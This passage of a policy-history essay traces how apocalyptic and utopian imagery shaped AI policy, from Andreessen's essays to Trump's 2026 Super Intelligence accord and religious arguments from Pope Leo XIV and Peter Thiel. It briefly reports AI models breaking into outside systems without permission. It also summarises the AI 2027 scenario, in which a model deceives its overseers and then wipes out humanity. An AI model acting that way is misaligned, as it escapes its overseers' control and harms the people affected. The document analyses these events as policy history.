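When California passed SB 53, the federal government was trying to get rid of state AI rules. In two essays in 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen had argued for leaving AI companies alone, and people close to Andreessen helped make policy when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In September 2026, after AI models had broken into outside computer systems, Trump got six companies to promise audits and internal controls. That day, he also ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".

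### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). The essay promises every child an infinitely patient tutor and every scientist, artist and political leader a similar assistant. Andreessen expected faster economic growth, new medicines and fewer deaths in war, because commanders would make better decisions. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), his firm's summary, adds that the free market should decide AI's future.

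Andreessen dismissed the fear of extinction as a category error. He argued that evolution gave living things a drive to survive, but that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. This doesn't answer the argument about off switches, which doesn't depend on AI having a drive to survive. He made a better objection when he asked what observation could show that the fear was wrong. In 2023, those who held it had few answers. Researchers have since tested models for deception and for breaking out of their limits, though no such test measures the probability of extinction.

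Andreessen also attacked his opponents' motives, borrowing the economists' phrase "Baptists and bootleggers." The phrase refers to the two groups that gained from America's ban on alcohol, believers who wanted it on moral grounds and smugglers who profited from it. His bootleggers were the heads of AI companies who wanted regulations that would keep out competitors. He thought the Baptists included a cult, which he compared to earlier movements that had expected the end of the world.

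Critics replied that Andreessen was preaching a doctrine of salvation himself. They could point to his second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, much of which is a creed, with sentence after sentence beginning "We believe". It calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", names "patron saints", and lists existential risk and tech ethics among the enemy's ideas. The resemblance to religion doesn't prove him wrong, but if it discredits people who predict extinction, it discredits him too.

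The manifesto also says that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Suppose that AI would save a million lives a year, and that a six-month delay would lower the chance of a disaster killing all eight billion people by 1 in 10,000:

lives lost through delay: 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000

lives saved on average: 8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000

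On these figures, the delay is worth it. If it lowered the chance by only 1 in 20,000, it would save 400,000 lives on average, but more people would die because of the delay. Nobody can estimate the effect of a delay that precisely, so neither side can settle the question with the argument about lost lives.

### From the essays to the White House

Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024. That month the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's Executive Order 14110 and support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". After the election Andreessen said he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida home, helping the incoming administration. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI under David Sacks, another investor.

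These appointments are better evidence of influence than similar wording would be, because they put people who shared Andreessen's outlook in charge of the policy. They do not show that the promise of salvation mattered more than money, since Andreessen's firm owned shares in AI and cryptocurrency companies, and he and Horowitz had also complained about Biden's approach to cryptocurrency and taxes.

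On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a new one that made American "dominance" in AI the goal. The new order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to write an action plan.

Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to other governments in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a successor to the Bletchley summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Andreessen had made the same argument about bootleggers, though distrust of large technology firms was already common in Vance's party. Vance promised less than Andreessen did, saying he expected AI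 to make workers more productive without replacing them.

Vance had been a venture capitalist, and his 2022 Senate campaign had depended on money from Peter Thiel, who later lectured on the Antichrist. But Vance also had an ordinary political reason for the speech, much of which attacked European regulations that cost American companies money. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

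The action plan appeared in July 2025. In it, Trump promised "a new frontier of scientific discovery" (GovCIO Media, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). The plan predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". Most of its recommendations were practical, such as faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations and more exports of American technology. It also recommended research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, tests of the most capable models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Officials who rejected talk of doom had kept part of the research agenda of people who feared doom, but justified that research on national security grounds.

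The administration stayed hostile to international rules. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

### Efforts to block state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and other opponents had talked mainly about protecting children from chatbots and musicians from imitations of their voices. These objections defeated the provision, and fears of human extinction played little part.

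Supporters tried again that autumn through a defence bill and failed. In December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The White House's June *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a proposal for Congress to override state laws without creating a new regulator.

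The campaign against state laws fits Andreessen's belief that delaying AI leads to deaths, but commercial interest could explain it without that belief. Companies that sell the same product in fifty states usually prefer one set of rules, and they prefer weak rules to strict ones.

### *AI 2027*

While the administration was promising a golden age, at least one of its leaders encountered a story about the end of the world, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over AI research and each helps build a better successor. China steals one of the models. In autumn 2027 the company's researchers find signs that its latest system is deceiving them, and a small committee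 has to decide whether to continue.

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee overseeing the AI's development continues because China is only months behind, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down and builds a system people can understand. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold enormous power.

*AI 2027* is fiction in its form, with invented firms, a plot and a turning point. Its authors also meant it as a forecast, and they published supporting papers on computing power, the speed of progress and the security of AI companies. A reader can check some of its predictions against events. But a story of this kind tends to seem more probable than it is, because every added detail makes it more vivid and less likely. If it depends on five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before,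 the whole has a probability of about 33 per cent:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The scenario could therefore be wrong in most of its details even if its general warning were right.

Vance is the clearest case of an official who said he had read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, meaning Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The committee in *AI 2027* has the same worry when it makes the fatal choice.

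Vance's remark shows that the scenario reached the vice president, but not that it changed a decision. His later conduct suggests that it didn't make him want regulation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that in September 2026 Vance was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

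### The accord and the new name

Federal policy began to change on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order focused on cybersecurity and asked companies to let the government see advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The arrangement was voluntary, and the government kept the details confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked Trump to publish them.

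On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should set up. In early December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

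| Layer of control | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, in training and in use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
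| Board committee | Oversee the other three | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering binding rules. Until the White House adopts such rules, a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment but no fine. SB 53 allows fines but lacks the accord's outside audits.

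The naming order told the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Agencies "will not acknowledge" the old terms, according to a passage quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the legal definition had not changed. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set, so "Super Intelligence" includes a program that recommends films. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition.

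Researchers had often used "superintelligence" to mean a machine that might kill everyone, but the federal government now uses the word to promote AI. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a federal website, announces a "race" that the country intends to win and a "new golden age" of human flourishing. This may make warnings harder to express in official documents, because anyone who asks Congress to prohibit superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2025, now seems to be asking it to prohibit all AI.

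Trump disliked the name "artificial intelligence" before the alarm of 2026. At the launch of the action plan in July 2025, he said he could not stand the word "artificial" and wanted to change it. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's view that he was rebranding the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Those calls may explain the timing of the renaming better than the idea of it. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found agencies still writing "AI" in December. That week Trump said the technology was "super" but might sometimes be "too super", and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

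### What brought the accord about

The public argument about extinction had intensified again a few weeks before the accord. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Ball says in his October 2026 essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that Coxon's posts set off the political scramble. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that this figure was "not unreasonable".

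But such warnings were not new, as Ball points out, and the administration had dismissed them since January 2025, so they cannot by themselves explain why policy changed in September 2026. The incidents of that summer were new. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed failures of their own. The accord asks companies to make sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which closely matches what had just happened. Basu also presents the accord as Washington's response to these failures.

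Fear of cyberattacks carried out by people is the most likely reason for the June order, which came before Coxon's resignation and most of the disclosures. It also explains part of the accord, which covers cybersecurity along with biological and chemical threats. It doesn't explain the attention to models acting on their own.

Public opinion probably affected the form of the accord more than its timing. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans wanted safety rules for AI even if these slowed development, so most voters already held this view while the administration was removing rules. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and a voluntary agreement let Trump respond to voters without imposing costs on the industry. The companies also had an interest in reassuring the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke at the signing about building public confidence, and Nvidia's Jensen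 Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned".

The apocalyptic image may still have contributed to the accord. Coxon's posts drew attention to incidents that people might otherwise have treated as technical faults. The accord also includes a request that companies monitor their models' "alignment", a term that, like much of the European code's vocabulary, came from people who feared extinction. But the incidents account for most of the accord's content, and no official involved is known to have cited fear of extinction as the reason for it.

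### Whether talk of extinction serves AI companies

Ball thinks the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. In his view, the companies have exploited old tales about intelligent machines to present their founders as geniuses whose creations only they can understand. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the fullest case for this charge. O'Sullivan argues that companies benefit from warning of extinction. The warnings, he says, make the product seem immensely powerful, which justifies high valuations for firms that have yet to show steady profits. They turn questions about surveillance and working conditions into puzzles about future machines. They also give each company a reason to hurry, since a less careful rival might otherwise build the technology first.

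In September 2026, Basu reports, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A prospectus is poor evidence of a marketing plan, because American companies must tell investors about serious risks and could face lawsuits if they leave them out. The warning may still have made the product sound more impressive.

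A related charge is that fear produces rules only large firms can afford. A $2 million audit costs a company with annual revenue of $10 billion 0.02 per cent of that revenue, and a company with $10 million 20 per cent. Andreessen and Vance made this argument from the right, and many critics of the industry make it from the left. SB 53 partly addresses it by exempting smaller developers from most of its duties. The accord binds only its six signatories, but they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If Congress turned those standards into law, the largest companies would have written the rules for their future competitors.

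The companies' later lobbying fits badly with the claim that they wanted fear of AI to bring them protective laws. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, which was consistent with that claim. But two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In March 2025 OpenAI asked the administration to shield companies from state laws. That August its president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation.

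This evidence is consistent with O'Sullivan's version, in which the companies use talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation. A voluntary accord that they police themselves is close to what he would predict. His account fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, supported SB 53 and gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. The account also fits Meta less well, because Meta sold AI while its chief scientist ridiculed the idea of extinction. If such talk were simply profitable, Meta would have had as much reason as any other company to use it.

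The Associated Press reported that on 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that includes xAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement not to compete by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. The lawsuit counts against the idea that companies risk nothing by supporting a slowdown. But it also rests on the theory that companies gain when they all slow down together, because customers then pay for products that improve more slowly. No court has yet decided whether there was an agreement.

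A company that slows down alone has more to lose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This is an expensive way to advertise, because Anthropic sells access to its newest models. But the delay was small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who tend to take the danger seriously, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Anthropic could also recover some of the cost through a better reputation with customers and governments.

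Turing and Wiener warned about the dangers of AI decades before there was an AI industry, so companies did not invent these warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak about the dangers freely. Some companies have probably profited from the warnings, but that doesn't show that the warnings are false or that the companies' leaders disbelieve them.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

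In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies began using the danger of AI as an argument against their rivals. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

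Wang went furthest. Giella quotes him warning against a "handover" of society to AI and saying that people could hardly keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. His company, Meta, had stayed out of both the extinction statement and the European code of practice. Wang joined Meta only in 2025 and may always have held this view, but he expressed it when it could embarrass a competitor. His warning therefore gives some support to the charge that such warnings serve companies, although it served Meta rather than the company best known for warning of extinction.

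Amodei told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic said it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report. Both accounts may be accurate, since employees can hold views that their chief executive rejects.

Amodei also distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear for a car but harder to apply in a government office. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to recommend a decision on each claim, and officials accept every recommendation because they have no time to check. The model only completes tasks, but its recommendations determine who receives public money.

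The images of salvation and apocalypse both describe the transfer of decisions from people to machines. People who expect a wise machine see it as a rescue from human error, and others see it as surrender. Under the accord, companies are asked to check that their models stay within limits the companies choose themselves. The accord does not settle which decisions people must keep.

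## Churches, the Antichrist and AI regulation

Pope Leo XIV and the investor Peter Thiel have both cited 1 Thessalonians 5 in support of opposite views on AI. In that chapter of the Bible, the apostle Paul warns that destruction will come suddenly while people are promising "peace and safety", and tells believers to stay awake. Leo quoted the instruction to stay awake when he called for public control of AI, while Thiel quoted "peace and safety" to warn against people who want such control. Both are Christians who mean their religious language literally, unlike the secular authors in whose work Geraci found religious patterns.

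### *Magnifica Humanitas*

The cardinals elected Leo XIV in May 2025, and two days later he told them that AI was one reason for his choice of name. An earlier pope, Leo XIII, had responded to industrialisation in 1891 with *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on the condition of workers. Leo XIV signed his own encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it ten days later (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026).

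*Magnifica Humanitas* draws on two biblical stories about building. In Genesis, people start building a tower at Babel to reach heaven, and God stops them by confusing their language. In the Book of Nehemiah, discouraged residents of Jerusalem rebuild the city's ruined walls together. Neither story ends with the destruction of the world, and even the builders of Babel survive after they abandon the tower and scatter.

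The encyclical also rejects the idea that human limits are errors to correct. This directly conflicts with writing that presents AI as a means of salvation. Kurzweil, for example, sees forgetting and dying as faults that engineers should fix.

In *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) explained why he had written that AI must be "disarmed". He chose the word to attract attention. He had heard about autonomous weapons that people could hardly control, and about algorithms that used prejudiced data to deny people healthcare or jobs. By disarming AI, he meant stopping it from being "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

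The encyclical makes demands about law, oversight, weapons and the pace of development. Governments could turn the demand about weapons into a treaty. It is less clear how a law would disarm hiring software, though the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems may be an answer.

Leo compared AI with both nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. He said that the Church has long worked for nuclear disarmament, and that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone. Eisenhower's plan for peaceful nuclear energy had left the weapons in place, but Leo began with disarmament, the policy that Baldus and Ferl think apocalyptic images tend to marginalise.

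Leo's argument is hardly apocalyptic. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, though with "perhaps even greater consequences", and told his audience not to fear it. He took Paul's instruction to stay awake from a passage about the return of Christ, but used it to recommend conscience and responsibility in decisions about technology. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, reported the concern that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival. That danger comes from weapons that governments choose to build, whereas MIRI fears a superintelligence that nobody can control.

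Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks, spoke at the launch, and Leo accepted his invitation to "walk together". The event gave the Church a technical expert and Anthropic a respected partner, but did not oblige the company to do anything. The investor Marc Andreessen, by contrast, had earlier mocked Leo's call for AI developers to show moral discernment, in a joke he posted in November 2025 and deleted after Christians and others objected.

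### Thiel's lectures

Peter Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who will rule before Christ returns. Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes them in detail. Thiel said that in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky's institute.

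The argument was not new for him. He had set out much of it in a conversation recorded in October 2024, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*. Pieced together from the lectures, his interviews and *EA as Antichrist*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI could destroy civilisation.
2. These dangers cross borders, so frightened people turn to world government. Thiel told the *New York Times* that this was "the default political solution", a remark that his friend Joe Lonsdale quotes in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*.
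3. If a world government became a tyranny, nobody could flee to another country or get help from one.
4. The Bible predicts a tyrant who promises "peace and safety". Today such a person could win power by talking constantly about Armageddon.
5. Stopping technology would also cause conflict, because people in a stagnant economy fight over limited resources, and AI is now the main source of growth.
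6. People should therefore worry more about a world state and accept more risk from AI.

Most of this argument doesn't depend on the Bible. A secular libertarian could accept every step except the fourth, which adds a reason to expect the tyrant. Thiel's opponents share some of his fear. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed a misguided world government that stops technological progress as one such risk. In 2019 he also argued that if some future technology made mass destruction easy, only intensive surveillance and strong global governance might prevent it. Thiel and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about which danger is greater.

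The second step of Thiel's argument is the weakest, because governments can limit a technology together without forming a world state. Inspectors have visited chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and the countries that signed it still govern themselves. MIRI wants an international halt to one line of research, which is far from stopping all science. But Thiel's worry becomes more reasonable if developers need less and less hardware to build a dangerous system, since enforcing a ban would then require closer surveillance of more people.

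The fourth step could also count against almost any ruler, because most governments promise safety. Palantir, the data company Thiel co-founded, sells surveillance tools to governments that want to prevent attacks. According to Reason, the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use these tools. Thiel partly concedes the point in transcripts quoted in *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’*, a hostile commentary from The Nerd Reich. He said that companies such as PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted" by the system they were supposed to offer an alternative to.

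That system includes much more than AI regulation. Thiel complained about tax treaties, sanctions and international payment networks, and said it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". Reason reports that he linked this loss of financial freedom to Revelation 13, in which nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Jay Michaelson makes the same complaint in Arc. Thiel's self-interest is a good reason to examine his argument closely, but it does not refute the argument. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed.

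Lichtenberg also finds an attack on AI regulators in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a 2026 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in First Things. But the essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that young people fear. Its main target is Hans Küng, a Catholic theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. Thiel's case against AI regulation comes from his lectures and interviews.

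### Theologians' replies

In March 2026 Thiel repeated his Antichrist lectures in Rome, near the Vatican. *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf* (Chua-Eoan, 2026) reports that Pope Leo and the Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas distanced themselves from his interpretation. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, had already published an essay that The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* lists as "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?" The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, quoted in Yuin Labs' *Termites*, objected that Thiel's reasoning turns any attempt to regulate AI into "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist".

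The most detailed reply, *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (Palaver, 2025), came before the San Francisco lectures, from an Austrian theologian who had known Thiel's ideas for years. It discusses the *katechon* (Greek for "restrainer"), a figure in 2 Thessalonians that holds back the "lawless one" until the end. Early Christians identified it with the Roman Empire. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, saw the Christian empire as the force that had held off the Antichrist. He wanted several great powers to divide the world among themselves to prevent a single world order.

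Palaver argues that a restrainer is only a human institution that uses some violence to prevent worse violence, and that people who treat it as holy lose the ability to criticise it. He points out that Paul's warning about "peace and security" applies to the restrainer too, because it offers security. The verse that Thiel uses against world government therefore counts equally against a strong state that promises to protect people from one. Thiel recognises some of this danger, and in his lectures he called the United States the natural candidate for both restrainer and Antichrist.

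Palaver sees an alternative to both empires and a world state. He prefers Pope Francis's image of a polyhedron, a solid with many faces, in which nations cooperate while keeping their own character. This answers Thiel's second step, though Palaver does not explain how these nations would stop one of their own from building a dangerous AI.

People with very different politics have invoked the restrainer. Palaver cites a March 2024 declaration by the World Russian People's Council, chaired by the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, which called the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war" and cast Russia as the restrainer against a satanic West. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part II* argues that the biblical term referred to events now long past and that political actors have applied it "self-servingly" ever since.

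Thiel writes that he is interested in the Antichrist mostly because "nobody else is talking about it". Farrow calls this untrue in *Corrupting the Katechon*, and the popularity of the *Left Behind* novels supports his view. The novels have sold tens of millions of copies since 1995, and in them the Antichrist becomes secretary-general of the United Nations and promises world peace. Many American evangelicals knew that story long before Thiel applied it to AI.

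### American evangelicals

Evangelicals who knew this story did not necessarily reach Thiel's conclusion. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders who had advised Trump, sent him an open letter on AI. They wanted the country to develop tools that cure diseases, but not uncontrollable autonomous machines smarter than people. Their position is close to that of the Future of Life Institute, which has sought religious allies and offered grants for religious projects on AI. The resemblance may come from contact between the groups as much as from theology. Later that year, Benanti signed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence.

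Other evangelical leaders have been more hopeful. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026), president of the National Association of Evangelicals, describes AI as a chance for great improvement if people give it a moral purpose. "We must shape AI before it shapes us," he writes. In October 2025 Kim had joined a multifaith coalition in Rome that declared AI must be ethical.

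Many churches worry more about how AI affects ordinary life than about the end of the world. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, a 2025 press article, reports that Catholic, evangelical and Baptist leaders were alarmed about AI's effects on families, relationships, work and the church itself. They urged caution in sermons and pressed legislators for limits on AI. Their concerns are mostly about present harms, and secular critics share several of them.

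Preachers who connect AI with the end of the world often turn to Revelation 13. The chapter describes the mark of the beast and an image of the beast that is given breath so that it can speak, which is easy to compare to a talking machine. Thiel used the same chapter to criticise financial surveillance. A congregation that believes in the prophecy could fear the company that builds AI, the government that regulates it, or both.

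The audience for such sermons is large. In a 2022 survey by the Pew Research Center, 39 per cent of American adults said that humanity was living in the end times, as did 63 per cent of evangelical Protestants. Pew asked the question seven months before the release of ChatGPT, so chatbots did not create the belief. The belief also does not necessarily lead people to demand regulation. Americans who thought they were living in the end times were somewhat less likely than others to call climate change a very serious problem. They may have thought that laws could not prevent what God had planned, but many were also Republicans, who tend to worry less about climate change.

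Some Christian writers treat technologists' warnings as evidence for spiritual claims about AI. In a 2023 essay, *The Universal*, Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and Orthodox convert with many American readers, repeated researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction. He then asked whether people were building a body for some spiritual power. The researchers were worried about machines with badly chosen goals, so their estimates do not support that idea. Kingsnorth may still influence readers who would ignore a computer scientist.

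Conservative Christians are also divided over Thiel. *AI, the Antichrist, and the Battle for Authority in the Digital Age* (2026), published by The Washington Stand, the news site of the evangelical lobbying group Family Research Council, describes the protests in Rome. The article declines to side with the protesters but says Thiel is wrong about some things.

### Religious arguments and government decisions

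Vice President JD Vance is a Catholic convert whose Senate campaign Thiel financed. In the May 2025 interview in which he discussed *AI 2027*, a year before the encyclical, Vance said that the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI but that the Church was. He was not offering the Church a say in legislation, and he continued to oppose strict rules for AI companies. Thiel worried in his lectures that Vance was "too close to the Pope", so Vance is a poor example of a follower of Thiel's theology.

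A better case for Thiel's influence is Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and Thiel's former chief of staff. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, as Thiel would want, but he presented this as a defence of national sovereignty and innovation and did not mention the Antichrist. Republican administrations' decades of distrust of international bodies and the benefit to American AI companies could also explain the policy. The connection between the two men therefore doesn't show that the religious part of Thiel's argument mattered. The same administration later sought safety promises from the companies in the White House accord.

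Josh Hawley, a conservative Christian senator from Missouri, told a conference in September 2025 that the transhumanist revolution was incompatible with American ideals. Later that month he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to submit them for federal testing. Hawley's beliefs may have strengthened his interest in regulating AI, but the two senators had already proposed licensing such models in 2023, and Hawley had been attacking large technology companies for years before.

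Churches' worries about children and families also resemble the arguments that helped defeat the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Parents' groups made those arguments too, so the resemblance does not show how much the churches contributed.

The Vatican takes part in the Geneva weapons talks and had supported binding rules for years before the encyclical. Six months after Leo called for AI to be disarmed, the military powers still blocked a mandate for a treaty.

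Six months is a short time for an encyclical to affect the law. Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. John Ryan, an American priest, used it to argue that workers had a right to a living wage, and he helped to draft Minnesota's minimum wage law in 1913, 22 years after the encyclical was published.

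## What the cases share and where they differ

In all ten cases, people described a technology in terms of apocalypse or salvation, and the decisions that followed also had more ordinary causes. For each case, the table lists the main images, the people who spread them, the decisions those images may have influenced, the strongest rival explanation and the highest grade of evidence for influence.

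| Case | Image | Carrier | Decision | Strongest rival explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Mushroom cloud; peaceful atom | Eisenhower; South Korean leaders | IAEA; South Korean reactors | Cold War strategy; scarce fuel | Use in the record |
| Recombinant DNA | Frankenstein's monster | Mayor Vellucci; newspapers | Cambridge's moratorium, hearings and ordinance | Scientists' own warnings; Vellucci's feud with Harvard | Use in the record |
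| Asteroids and space settlement | Deadly impact; refuge on Mars | Astronomers; film-makers; Musk | NASA's planetary defence budget | Plans to send astronauts to an asteroid | Use in the record |
| Three films | Machines that start wars or hunt people | Reagan; Biden's aide; campaigners | Computer security directive; AI order; weapons talks | Expert warnings and work already under way | Testimony for *WarGames*, weaker for the others |
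| AI safety research | All-powerful machine with the wrong goal | Yudkowsky; Bostrom | Grants from Musk and Open Philanthropy | Rapid progress in AI | Testimony |
| European Union law | Frankenstein and the Golem; later, loss of control | Delvaux; alignment researchers | Robotics resolution; rules on systemic risk | Pressure from critics of present harms and small businesses | Use in the record |
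| British summit and institute | Human extinction | Center for AI Safety; company heads | Summit; public testing of models | National security and diplomacy | Testimony |
| California's two bills | Catastrophe, dismissed as science fiction | Opponents more than supporters | Veto of SB 1047; signing of SB 53 | Lighter duties on companies | Use in the record |
| American federal policy | Golden age; extinction | Andreessen; worried researchers | Deregulation in 2025; accord in 2026 | Commercial interest; hacking incidents | Use in the record |
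| Churches | Babel; the Antichrist | Leo XIV; Thiel | None traced to either man's religious argument | Older distrust of international bodies | Resemblance |

No case reaches the fourth grade, which requires a change that rival explanations do not account for. *WarGames* comes closest, because experts' warnings alone had produced no presidential policy. The grades measure how good the surviving evidence is, not how large the influence was. An official could still have acted on a story without ever mentioning it. In all ten cases, somebody already suspected that an image had mattered, so the cases cannot show how often a vivid image has no effect.

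### What the images changed

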